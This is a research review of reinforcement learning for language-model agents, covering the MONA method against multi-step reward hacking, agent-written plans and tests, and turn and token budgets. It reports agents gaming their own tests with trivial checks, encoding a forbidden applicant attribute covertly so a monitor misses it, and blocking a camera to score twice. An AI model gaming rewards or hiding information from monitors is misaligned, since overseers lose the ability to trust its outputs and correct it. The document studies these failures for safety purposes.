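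Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designer wouldn't want. A chatbot that flatters users to get good ratings does this in a single step. Shortening the optimisation horizon is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the reward and no single step is enough. For example, an agent might write weak tests and then write bad code that passes them. The weak tests earn little by themselves, and the bad code would fail proper tests.

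Multi-step hacks are harder to catch than single-step ones because each step can look harmless, and early steps can undermine the checks on later ones. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, but Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for cases where developers don't notice it.

### The objective and the theorem

Myopic optimisation drops every later reward from the return, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. Training then gives the agent no reason to prepare for later steps. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, makes up for this with a second reward. For an action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, the quantity to maximise is

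$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, but it must judge the action without seeing its outcome.

The researchers let the agent complete an episode, then split the record into one-step episodes before updating the model. The policy gradient therefore credits each action only with its own two rewards.

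Their theorem concerns control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling that thing could increase its reward. Formally, this requires a causal path from the action, through that thing, to a reward included in the objective. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to influence everything up to the end of the episode. Under MONA, the paths stop at the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval.

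Unlike the power-seeking theorems, this result doesn't depend on counting reward functions. But it follows almost directly from the definition of the objective, and it describes what training rewards, not what a trained model will do. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making an action look better to a human rater than it is.

### Tests that the agent writes for its own code

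In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 short Python problems. For each problem, the agent wrote ten tests, which another copy of the model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote the code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a penalty for length.

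Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same scores for both steps. They differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted towards the test-writing step.

Suppose trivial and thorough tests both earn the maximum quality reward of 0.1, and the agent's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with 0.7 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so it reinforces trivial tests. MONA credits the step with 0.1 in both cases.

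The results fit this calculation. Over ten runs per method, ordinary reinforcement learning earned more observed reward than MONA, but its code did worse on high-quality tests that the agent had never seen. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code called Python's sorting function.

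Two features of the set-up probably made the hack more attractive or easier to find. The length penalty typically ranged from 0.2 to 1, so it could cancel the whole reward for passing the tests, and trivial tests allowed much shorter code. The researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. But these features don't explain why only one agent learned the hack, since both methods shared them and both agents tried the hack during training.

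The experiment also shows that scoring each step isn't enough. The ordinary agent received a score for its tests too, but training still credited those tests with the later reward.

### Hidden information in loan review

In the second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The model was not supposed to consider the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it. The researchers invented the applications so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

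In five runs, agents under ordinary reinforcement learning scored above this limit, although the monitor almost never flagged anything. Their summaries passed information about nationality to the decision step in a form that the monitor did not detect. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced these agents' performance, which confirms that they were using it. MONA agents scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

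Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the two steps worked together, by giving the ordinary agent's summaries to a copy of the model that they had not trained. Early in training, the copy used the summaries almost as well as the agent did, so the hack needed little coordination. Later, the agent used them clearly better than the copy did, which suggests that its writing and reading of summaries had adapted to each other.

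In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The agent still avoided mentioning nationality explicitly and passed it on covertly. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention it before this training. The monitor's penalty therefore wasn't necessary for the concealment, although the reward for the final decision still gave the agent a reason to pass on the information.

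### Longer horizons in Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a simple game on a four-by-four board, to study intermediate horizons, which two-step episodes can't test. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designer wants the agent to push in one box, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

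A second box adds 1 to the reward. Since an episode lasts at most 50 steps, the extra steps reduce the reward by at most 0.5. An agent that counts all later rewards therefore gains by blocking the camera whenever it has time to finish.

The researchers calculated the best behaviour for optimisation horizons from 1 step to all 50. With a horizon of $M$ steps, the agent counts the next $M$ rewards and one approval score for everything beyond them. Written so that $M = 1$ gives MONA, the quantity is

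$$\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{j-i}\, r^I(s_j, a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M-1}, a_{i+M-1})$$

Setting $M = 50$ leaves nothing for the approval to cover, so the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike discounting, the method completely ignores rewards beyond the cutoff.

With a horizon of 1 and accurate approval, the agent did not learn to hack the reward by blocking the camera. As the horizon grew, it did so from more of the starting positions. The range of safe horizons depended on the game, and hacking appeared only at longer horizons when the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera.

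The agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when approval was noisier, although some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, it also needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it avoided hacking better than with very noisy approval.

These calculations did not involve a neural network, so the researchers also trained a small one with PPO, using ten runs per method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from their published data:

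| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The MONA agent might have avoided the hack only because it never discovered it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a network that always hacked. Training with MONA removed the hack in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch, so changing the incentives was enough even when the network had already learned to hack.

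A longer horizon can lower even the observed reward. The paper gives a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The second agent chooses a path that looks better over two steps but then leads to a large loss.

### How one-step training can produce long-range behaviour

A MONA agent can still prepare for later steps because the overseer rewards preparation. For example, it can learn to write good tests before the code exists if the overseer recognises good tests. Pretraining also provides some long-range behaviour. A language model trained to predict one token at a time can write a coherent paragraph.

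Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with a short optimisation horizon can still perform well over a whole episode if the approval it receives reflects future reward. If the approval equals the reward that an expert would earn after the action, an agent that maximises the MONA objective does at least as well as the expert in every situation. If the approval equals the reward that an optimal policy would earn after the action, the agent's behaviour is optimal over the whole episode.

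The second result also shows how the protection can fail. In Camera Dropbox, the optimal policy for the observed reward blocks the camera. An approval score based on that policy's later reward would train the agent to block the camera even with a horizon of one step. MONA's safety therefore depends on the overseer disapproving of the hack, or at least seeing no benefit in its early steps.

In the loan environment, for example, the researchers had an untrained copy of the agent make the loan decision and used the result as approval, instead of asking a model to judge the summary. Hacking returned, even though training counted no reward from the agent's own later step. The agent learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality, because those summaries produced better outcomes.

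Asking a better forecaster can cause the same problem. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice information hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the developer would object. At the extreme, an overseer who lets the agent finish the task and reports the final reward recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) instead treats the final outcome as the objective that step rewards should preserve. It proves that they do so only if, in every situation, all the best actions under the step rewards are also among the best for the outcome. A myopic score can fail this condition if it does not account for earlier evidence. Such a mismatch is a defect when the aim is to preserve the outcome objective, but MONA depends on it wherever the outcome reward favours a hack.

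The study also trained models on a task where an agent pays for information from tools before answering. Outcome rewards and step rewards led to different decisions. Step rewards that agreed better with the outcome shifted those decisions accordingly. This supports the view that the choice of reward affects how an agent plans, but the study does not test whether a shorter horizon prevents reward hacking.

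### What a shorter horizon costs and leaves unsolved

MONA can prevent agents from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The paper's example is AlphaGo's move 37 in a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they consider better monitoring sufficient. In their coding experiment, MONA produced better code because the observed reward was poor. Ignoring later rewards helps less when automatic tests reliably measure what the developer wants.

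The method also does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the coding environment, the agent could have written code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. If a step is an hour of unsupervised work, a complete hack may fit inside it. Developers can make steps smaller, but an overseer still has to be able to judge each one.

Some unwanted behaviour results from not looking far enough ahead. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested models on small text-based boards with an observed reward and a hidden one that better reflects the designer's intention. In a boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini settled into moving back and forth between two squares to collect a reward repeatedly. Its observed reward averaged 9.43, while a Qwen model that completed laps averaged 24.07, so the loop was a poor strategy even by the observed reward. More foresight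 might have prevented it.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on these boards and found that reinforcement learning widened the gap between observed and hidden reward. They attribute this to models settling on locally rewarding strategies before discovering safer ones. They didn't test MONA, but a shorter horizon would not obviously help here unless the approval favoured the safer strategy.

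Even perfect myopic training doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks. The agent may have learned a tendency to pursue them elsewhere in its training. It could also take the first step of a hack for an innocent reason and then find that the second step is rewarded immediately. For example, if a box blocks the camera while the agent is moving it for another purpose, even a one-step agent may have a reason to push in both boxes.

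The evidence also comes from environments that the researchers built to make hacking easy to observe. They left another environment out of the main results because it was inconclusive. In it, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win at low prices. The longer horizon of ordinary reinforcement learning made this cooperation worthwhile, but training did not make it stable. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but eventually bid up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

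Heath has extended the work but hasn't independently replicated its main neural-network result, since the rates in the table come from the original data. Heath's new experiments replace the ideal overseer in Camera Dropbox with two simple models that predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best run had no hacking, but the agent did what the designer intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

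No published experiment appears to have tested MONA on language-model episodes of dozens or hundreds of steps. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, also leaves multi-turn training to future work.

Reward hacking may be worse on larger tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) found that its measure of reward hacking by coding agents rose with the size of the program they had to write, reaching up to 100 percentage points on tasks of more than 25,000 lines. It attributes this mainly to interactions between a program's parts, which multiply faster than the tests for individual features. But the benchmark varies the size of the task, not the agents' optimisation horizon, and the increase may only reflect that larger programs leave more for the tests to miss.

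## Plans, task lists and tests that agents write for themselves

Suppose an agent reads a bug report and writes a list: find the faulty function, write a test that fails, fix the function, run the test again. The list affects the result only because it stays in the context and influences what the model does later. A test that the agent saves to a file also affects the result only by influencing later steps. Both are written instrumental subgoals, and a grader that checks only the final program gives no credit for either.

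An outcome reward credits the words of a plan like everything else in the episode. Suppose an agent writes a plan in half its attempts at a task, and succeeds in 40% of the attempts with a plan and 30% of those without. The baseline is then 0.35, and attempts with a plan get an average advantage of +0.05 (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation), so training makes plans more common. If plans made no difference to success, their average advantage would be zero, and planning could persist as a habit unless the reward also penalised length.

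### One repair, from plan to test to patch

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-step run in which DeepSeek-R1 fixed a bug from SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-agent harness had given the model a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch.

The agent opened the faulty file in step 1. In steps 2 and 3 it wrote and ran a test to reproduce the bug, and in step 4 it edited the file. In steps 5 to 7 it wrote and ran a more thorough test, and in step 8 it edited the file again to handle unusual cases. It reran the test in step 9 and submitted the patch.

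The benchmark grades only the final code, with tests of its own, so the agent's two tests could help only by improving the patch.

### Four sources of the same behaviour

In that run, the plan came from the prompt. Some harnesses require the agent to write a to-do list. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) prints a system prompt that requires the agent to do this first on any task of about three steps or more. The harness shows the list to the model before every turn and sends a reminder if there isn't one. An agent that keeps a neat list under these conditions may just be following instructions.

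The second source is imitation. When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from the prompt, Devstral-small, a small coding model, still went through all four phases in most runs. GPT-5 mini usually skipped only the reproduction test, while two DeepSeek models mostly just found the relevant code and patched it. The models had evidently learned different routines in training, but the experiment can't show whether they did so from examples or rewards.

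Developers can also reward such behaviour directly. For Composer 2, Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Cursor reported no reward for writing or following a plan. The to-do penalty doesn't necessarily encourage lists, because a model can avoid it by finishing the items, ticking them off regardless, or never making a list. Cursor also monitored training for new habits, such as leaving long chains of thought in code comments, and occasionally added further rewards in response. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the next version, Composer 2.5, was rewarded for brevity and elegance as well as success. Tidy working habits in these models are therefore weak evidence of what a model would learn if it were rewarded only for success.

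Lastly, a model can discover these practices during reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes. In *Composer*, its announcement of the first model in the series, Cursor says the model learned "on its own" during reinforcement learning to write and run unit tests. Cursor does not report how often the model did this before and after that training.

### What changed in AppWorld

In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 72 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, with up to 40 interactions per episode. The reward was the share of a task's tests that the agent passed, with nothing extra for planning or looking things up. The agent's success rate rose from 39.2% to 71.3% on the standard test set and from 21.0% to 45.7% on the harder one.

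They then compared the model's behaviour before and after training on separate validation tasks, with three attempts at each:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation lookups per attempt | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Frequency of giving up after a failed call to an app | 0.23 | 0.076 |
| Execution errors per turn | 0.23 | 0.082 |
| Turns that submit several blocks of code at once (rate) | 0.080 | 0.013 |
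| "Assume" and related words per attempt | 0.68 | 0.024 |
| The word "dummy" per attempt | 0.18 | 0.029 |

The word counts in the last two rows reflect real mistakes. In one task, the agent had to remind its user's roommates about unpaid requests on Venmo, a payment app. The untrained model assumed who the roommates were and reminded the wrong people, while the trained one looked them up in the phone's contacts. "Dummy" mostly appeared when the model invented a placeholder password instead of finding the real one.

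Looking up documentation counts as a subgoal here because it earns no reward until a later call works. Submitting one block of code at a time also lets the agent use each result to decide on the next step. Training also improved recovery from errors. When the phone app rejected a search because the agent hadn't logged in, the untrained model treated the app as unusable and moved on, whereas the trained model usually fixed such errors.

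This is good evidence that outcome reward can strengthen useful intermediate steps without rewarding them separately. It is weaker evidence that agents discover such steps during training, because the untrained model already consulted the documentation three times per attempt. Training made this existing behavior more frequent and more consistent. The trained agent still varied its approach. In 100 attempts at one task, it succeeded 98 times, using 94 different sequences of calls. Chen and colleagues trained with a single limit on interactions, so their results can't show whether longer episodes would have changed these behaviors more or less.

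### Learning when to plan

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) found that explicit plans were harder to learn from reward alone. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to play Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools. In one set of runs, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the ordinary model, and an agent whose prompt invited it to write plans did worse than one whose prompt asked only for actions.

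A larger model then played 1,024 games to provide examples for imitation, writing a new plan every 2 to 12 steps. One copy of the small model learned to imitate the larger model's plans and actions, while another learned the same actions with the plans deleted. The copy that had seen plans progressed further in the game, and it kept its advantage when both copies went on to reinforcement learning.

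Outcome reward therefore made planning useful only after the model had learned to plan reasonably well by imitation. This is consistent with RAGEN, where the reasoning of tiny models got shorter in Sokoban. A stronger model might not need examples to imitate.

More planning wasn't always better. Without any training, a 70-billion-parameter model did best when it planned at intermediate intervals, and worse when it planned before every action or never. In a maze-like search task, the agent that always planned went back on itself most. Paglieri and colleagues define the benefit of a new plan $p_t$ over the old plan $p_{t-1}$ as

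$$A_{\text{plan}} = \mathbb{E}\big[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\big]$$

where $V$ is the expected future reward and $c_t$ is the agent's context. A new plan is worth writing if this benefit exceeds its cost in tokens, time and unstable behaviour. The agent never calculates the formula. Reinforcement learning adjusts how often it plans according to the reward, less a charge for the tokens in each plan.

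The trained agent also handled its plans slightly better. A language model judged that it completed 20% of them and sensibly replaced 41%, compared with 16% and 35% after imitation alone.

### Whether agents follow what they write

An agent whose plan begins with reading the code would probably have read the code anyway, so an action that matches the plan doesn't show that the plan caused it. *The Default Trap* (2026) describes a test for whether it did. The agent receives either no plan or one of two plans that differ only in one priority, such as whether to check hotel ratings or prices first. If the agent's first lookup changes with that priority, the plan is influencing what it does.

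Liu and colleagues altered plans on a larger scale, in 21,120 runs with four models. All four solved fewer problems without the standard plan. When the researchers removed only the step of writing a test to reproduce the problem, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote such tests less consistently than with no plan at all, so the plan did influence them. But when the plan put the test after the patch, Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for every model, which suggests its influence otherwise fades.

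Some of the losses had little to do with planning. When the plan left out the reproducing test, DeepSeek-R1 wrote commands in the wrong format in 349 runs. The plans came from the harness, so the experiment shows more about how models treat instructions than how they treat their own intentions.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow plans they wrote themselves. A plan counted as followed if the agent carried out every step in order, even with extra actions in between. The share of plans followed ranged from 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software bugs to 68% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on WebArena. Agents followed longer plans much less often. On Mind2Web, another web benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed 39% of plans with four or five steps and 10% of those with eight to ten.

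This fall doesn't necessarily mean that agents pay less attention to long plans. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step completes 33% of five-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. Departing from a plan can also be the right response to new information.

Still, when the harness made the agent work through its plan in the declared form, success rose from 48% to 92% on household tasks in ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. The best form on ALFWorld was to try several plans and pick the most promising result, so extra attempts may explain part of the gain there.

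Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how a written plan affects a model's internal states. They had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan early in an ALFWorld task, then replayed the same actions and observations with the plan removed from the history. The model's internal states in the two versions differed by 0.453 at the first action after the plan and by 0.110 at the second. The plan could still have been having an indirect effect at the second action, because both histories by then contained an action and a thought that it had shaped. In Qwen3, a reasoning model, the difference grew over time.

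Keeping the plan didn't preserve performance either when the harness dropped most of the history. In a separate test, the agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, 22.0% with only the instructions and the latest messages, and 20.7% with those and the plan. The surviving records are too incomplete for a proper statistical analysis, but the gap between full and reduced history is large. An agent apparently needs to know what it has already done and found, which a plan written at the start of the task can't contain.

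### When the subgoal loses its purpose

A test that the agent writes can be wrong, in which case passing it doesn't help. Liu and colleagues found 96 cases across the four models in which an agent solved a problem without the plan but failed with it. Only 31 held up in repeated runs, so chance explains many of them. In the cases they inspected, the agent followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug, wrote an incorrect test, and then repeatedly patched and retested without success. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. It might have remembered that patch from training, but the failed cycles still show how an agent can keep pursuing a wrong subgoal instead of solving the problem.

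Agents may also write tests out of habit, with little benefit on average. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on the same 500 bugs. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the bugs and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because models differ in many other ways, the researchers also changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of bugs solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

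Checking can still be useful. The count covers only files with typical test names, so it misses quick checks on the command line and runs of the project's existing tests. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation. Many of the agents' test files printed values more often than they checked conditions, which suggests that agents use them partly to see what the program is doing.

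If passing a test earns reward, training can make the tests an agent writes serve their purpose less well. The MONA paper's ordinary agent was rewarded this way and learned to write trivial tests. Penalizing unfinished items on a task list carries a similar risk. Suppose an agent moving a program to a new database lists "update the backup script", then discovers before reaching that item that nobody uses the script. It should delete the item, but the penalty could teach it to update the script anyway, unless items that no longer matter are exempt. Cursor's report doesn't describe how its penalty treats such items.

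### Written plans and planning inside the model

The reasoning an agent writes can help determine its next action. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent had to move files whose locks could change during the task. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B acted on the outdated state, moving the currently locked file in 17 test pairs and the unlocked one in 4. With its own written reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) took reasoning from one decision and inserted it into another that had led to a different action. When most of the reasoning was inserted, the model's preferred action followed the inserted text in 68.9% of 396 cases.

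But the link between text and action depends on the model and its training. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave models a plausible but wrong argument for one of two actions. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time, while a version trained to judge actions followed it only 28.25% of the time, so the trained model's choice depended on more than the argument. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) found that, in a robot controller, reversing the action stated in the reasoning changed 18.8% of the gripper commands, while replacing the reasoning with gibberish changed 22.2%. This suggests that the controller's actions depended on having some text there, but not reliably on its meaning.

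A well-written plan alone is therefore poor evidence of foresight. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), which checks agents' plans against exact rules, likewise found little evidence that planning prompts or agent designs make models competent planners.

The absence of a written plan is just as hard to interpret. When Paglieri and colleagues raised the penalty for planning tokens, their agent wrote fewer plans but played almost as well. They suggest that it had begun to plan internally. It may instead have learned good reactions to common situations, or the plans may have added little by that stage of training.

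## Learning to spend a limited budget of steps and tokens

With an outcome reward, a discount factor of 1 and no penalty per turn, training doesn't directly reward using fewer steps or tokens unless the agent might otherwise reach the cap before succeeding. The agent may still learn to use fewer, because each unnecessary turn is another chance to make a mistake. For instance, CompactionRL's fully trained model made fewer tool calls than the untrained one, without any reward for brevity.

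### The implicit price of a turn

If a run that hits the cap earns zero, using up a turn can cost the agent part of its chance of success. Let $V(s,n)$ be the chance of success from situation $s$ with $n$ turns left. The implicit price of a turn is then

$$V(s,n) - V(s,n-1)$$

Suppose an agent has written a patch that has an 80% chance of being correct. It can submit the patch in one turn, or first spend five turns on a check that raises the chance to 90%.

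| Turns left | Submit now | Check, then submit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 90% |
| 6 | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 0% |

An agent with 30 turns left can run the check and still submit. If it starts the check with four left, it runs out of turns before it can submit and loses an 80% chance of success. The sixth-last turn adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success because it makes the check possible, the last turn adds 80 because the agent needs it to submit, and the others add nothing.

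An agent rarely knows how many turns the rest of a job will take, so a wasted turn can lower its chance of success across a wider range of remaining budgets than if it knew. Suppose it will succeed 80% of the time if it has enough turns, and is equally likely to need any number from 11 to 20. Wasting a turn with 20 left lowers its chance of success from 80% to 72%, while wasting one with 40 left has no effect. When the cap is far above what the tasks require, a wasted turn barely lowers the chance of success, which fits the plateau that Zhang and colleagues found when they raised the cap.

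Developers can also set an explicit price. For Composer 2, Cursor subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted sum of the run's tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the curve's shape. The added penalty for one more unit of $x$ is the slope of the curve, $(1+kx)^{-q}$, which falls as the run gets longer. With $q = 0.5$, for example, the added penalty has halved by the time $kx$ reaches 3. The penalty therefore discourages extra use most strongly on short, easy jobs, whereas a cap has the most effect on runs that are about to reach it. Cursor credits the penalty with teaching the model efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel.

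### When the agent can't see its budget

An agent that doesn't know how many turns remain has to act the same way whether it has many left or few. Suppose that when the patch is ready, half the runs have 30 turns left and half have four. An agent that always checks the patch succeeds 45% of the time, and one that never checks it succeeds 80% of the time. An agent that can see the number of turns left checks only when it has time, and succeeds 85% of the time.

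An agent without this information would therefore learn from training never to check, even when it has plenty of time. It would learn to check only if more than eight in nine runs left enough turns. Either way, it would learn a pace that suits the average run.

If the cap is the same for every task, an agent could in principle count the turns in its history and learn the cap from experience. This doesn't work if the cap varies between tasks and the agent isn't told what it is, and it is harder if compaction removes earlier turns.

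### Adding a budget counter at test time

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether already trained models use their budget better when they can see it, with no further training. Their agents answered difficult questions using one tool to search the web and another to open pages, each with its own budget. The standard agent followed ReAct, a common loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls.

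Budget Tracker adds a few lines after every tool response showing how much of each budget the agent has used and how much remains. The prompt also includes instructions for different levels of remaining budget. With at least 70% left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once and open up to three pages. With 10% to 30% left, it should send one focused query and open at most one page. Below 10%, it should avoid the depleted tool unless one more call is essential.

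These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 web questions that require persistent searching:

| Agent | Budget per tool | Correct | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| ReAct | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| ReAct | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| ReAct with Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

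The standard agent's accuracy leveled off at a budget of 100, although the agent used only about 14 searches on average. It stopped because it judged either that it had found the answer or that it was stuck. With the tracker, accuracy kept rising as the budget grew.

With a budget of 10, the agent with the tracker was as accurate as the standard agent with a budget of 100, while using 40% fewer searches and costing 31% less. But it used slightly more searches, opened nearly twice as many pages and cost more than the standard agent with the same budget of 10. Part of the benefit therefore came from using more of the budget, particularly to read whole pages.

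At a budget of 100, the tracker improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points across three models and three search benchmarks. The gain was much larger in coding. On SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 tool calls, the tracker raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 36.8% to 55.4%, while the average number of calls hardly changed, from 46.0 to 45.7. The standard agent was probably still working when it ran out of calls on many tasks, since its success rate rose to 63.0% with a limit of 70. With the tracker, the rate at that limit was 70.0%.

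BATS, the full system, adds two budget-aware modules. The first keeps a branching checklist of what the agent has tried and what it still plans to try. The second checks each proposed answer against the question and decides whether to accept it, continue, or switch to another approach with the remaining budget. The agent keeps making new attempts until a budget runs out, and a model then picks the best answer.

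With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, about twice the standard agent's rate. But it used about 87 searches per question and cost about $1.10, roughly eleven times as much as the standard agent. When BATS stopped at the first answer that passed its check, its accuracy was 18.7%. With this early stopping, removing the planning module lowered accuracy to 17.0%, and removing the checking module lowered it to 15.4%.

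A fairer comparison is to run the standard agent several times on each question and take the majority answer. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, BATS reached 37% accuracy for about 23 cents per question, while majority voting cost more than 50 cents for a similar result.

These experiments show that capable models can use a budget counter without further training. The prompt included instructions for searching at each budget level, so the experiments don't show that the models would have worked out how to use the counter on their own. They also don't show that long training episodes teach models to use their budget sparingly. The standard agent's behaviour suggests that its earlier training had not taught it to make full use of a large budget.

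### Training with budgets that vary

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces BudgetMix, a training method that draws each task's turn limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of turns. The prompt shows the total number of turns and how many remain, and a run that uses all its turns without succeeding gets zero reward. The paper compares BudgetMix with training that always uses the full limit but shows the same counter.

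One of their tasks was programming, with up to ten turns in which the model could submit a program, see the test results and revise it. The table gives the share of problems that Qwen3-8B solved in at least one of eight attempts, after training with GRPO:

| Training | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 51.6% | 54.6% | 56.8% |
| Always the full limit | 31.5% | 54.5% | 60.8% | 66.5% |
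| Varied limits | 45.5% | 59.8% | 64.6% | 66.8% |

Training with the full limit made the model better with plenty of turns and clearly worse with few, although a model could in principle solve every problem in one turn. The counter didn't prevent the decline. GRPO with the full limit never beat the untrained model at a quarter of the turns, across all four tasks and both model sizes. Training with varied limits scored 7.5 points higher than full-limit training at a quarter of the turns and about one point higher at the full limit, averaged over three training algorithms.

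The likely reason is that a bad early attempt does no harm when the agent has time to correct it. Zhu and colleagues compared the next actions of the untrained model and the model trained with the full limit in the same situations. In programming, the trained model's action was better in only 46.8% of ordinary situations, but in 67.3% of situations that followed a deliberately introduced error. As training went on, success over whole runs rose while the quality of single programs fell. When the limits varied during training, quality held steady or rose slightly.

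So the agents trained with varied limits made better early attempts rather than just stopping sooner. The measure of quality is imperfect, though, because it scores each program by the share of tests it passes, and a rough draft that fails tests can still be a sensible way to get feedback when extra turns carry no penalty. In the study's grid game, FrozenLake, the measure discounted later success by 5% per step, so slow routes scored lower than fast ones even though both earned the same outcome reward.

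Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a visible budget more directly in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld and on a simple grid world. On AppWorld, separate versions of each model learned to manage steps, app calls, or tokens. The prompt stated the total budget, and the agent saw what remained after every turn. Training used no discounting.

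A control model saw the same budget information but was rewarded only for task success. It spent about the same whatever budget the prompt stated. Seeing a budget therefore did not teach it to limit its spending when exceeding the budget had no consequences.

Other versions lost reward for overspending. The simplest rule let a run continue past its budget but gave it zero reward, even if it succeeded. Its success rate within budget averaged 3.3 points below that of the best method at each budget. When runs were stopped at the budget instead, the average gap was 7.6 points. Lamb and colleagues suggest that letting runs continue helps because training can then also discourage the actions taken after the limit. A penalty of −1 for overspending generally kept agents within budget most often, but they solved fewer tasks, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit.

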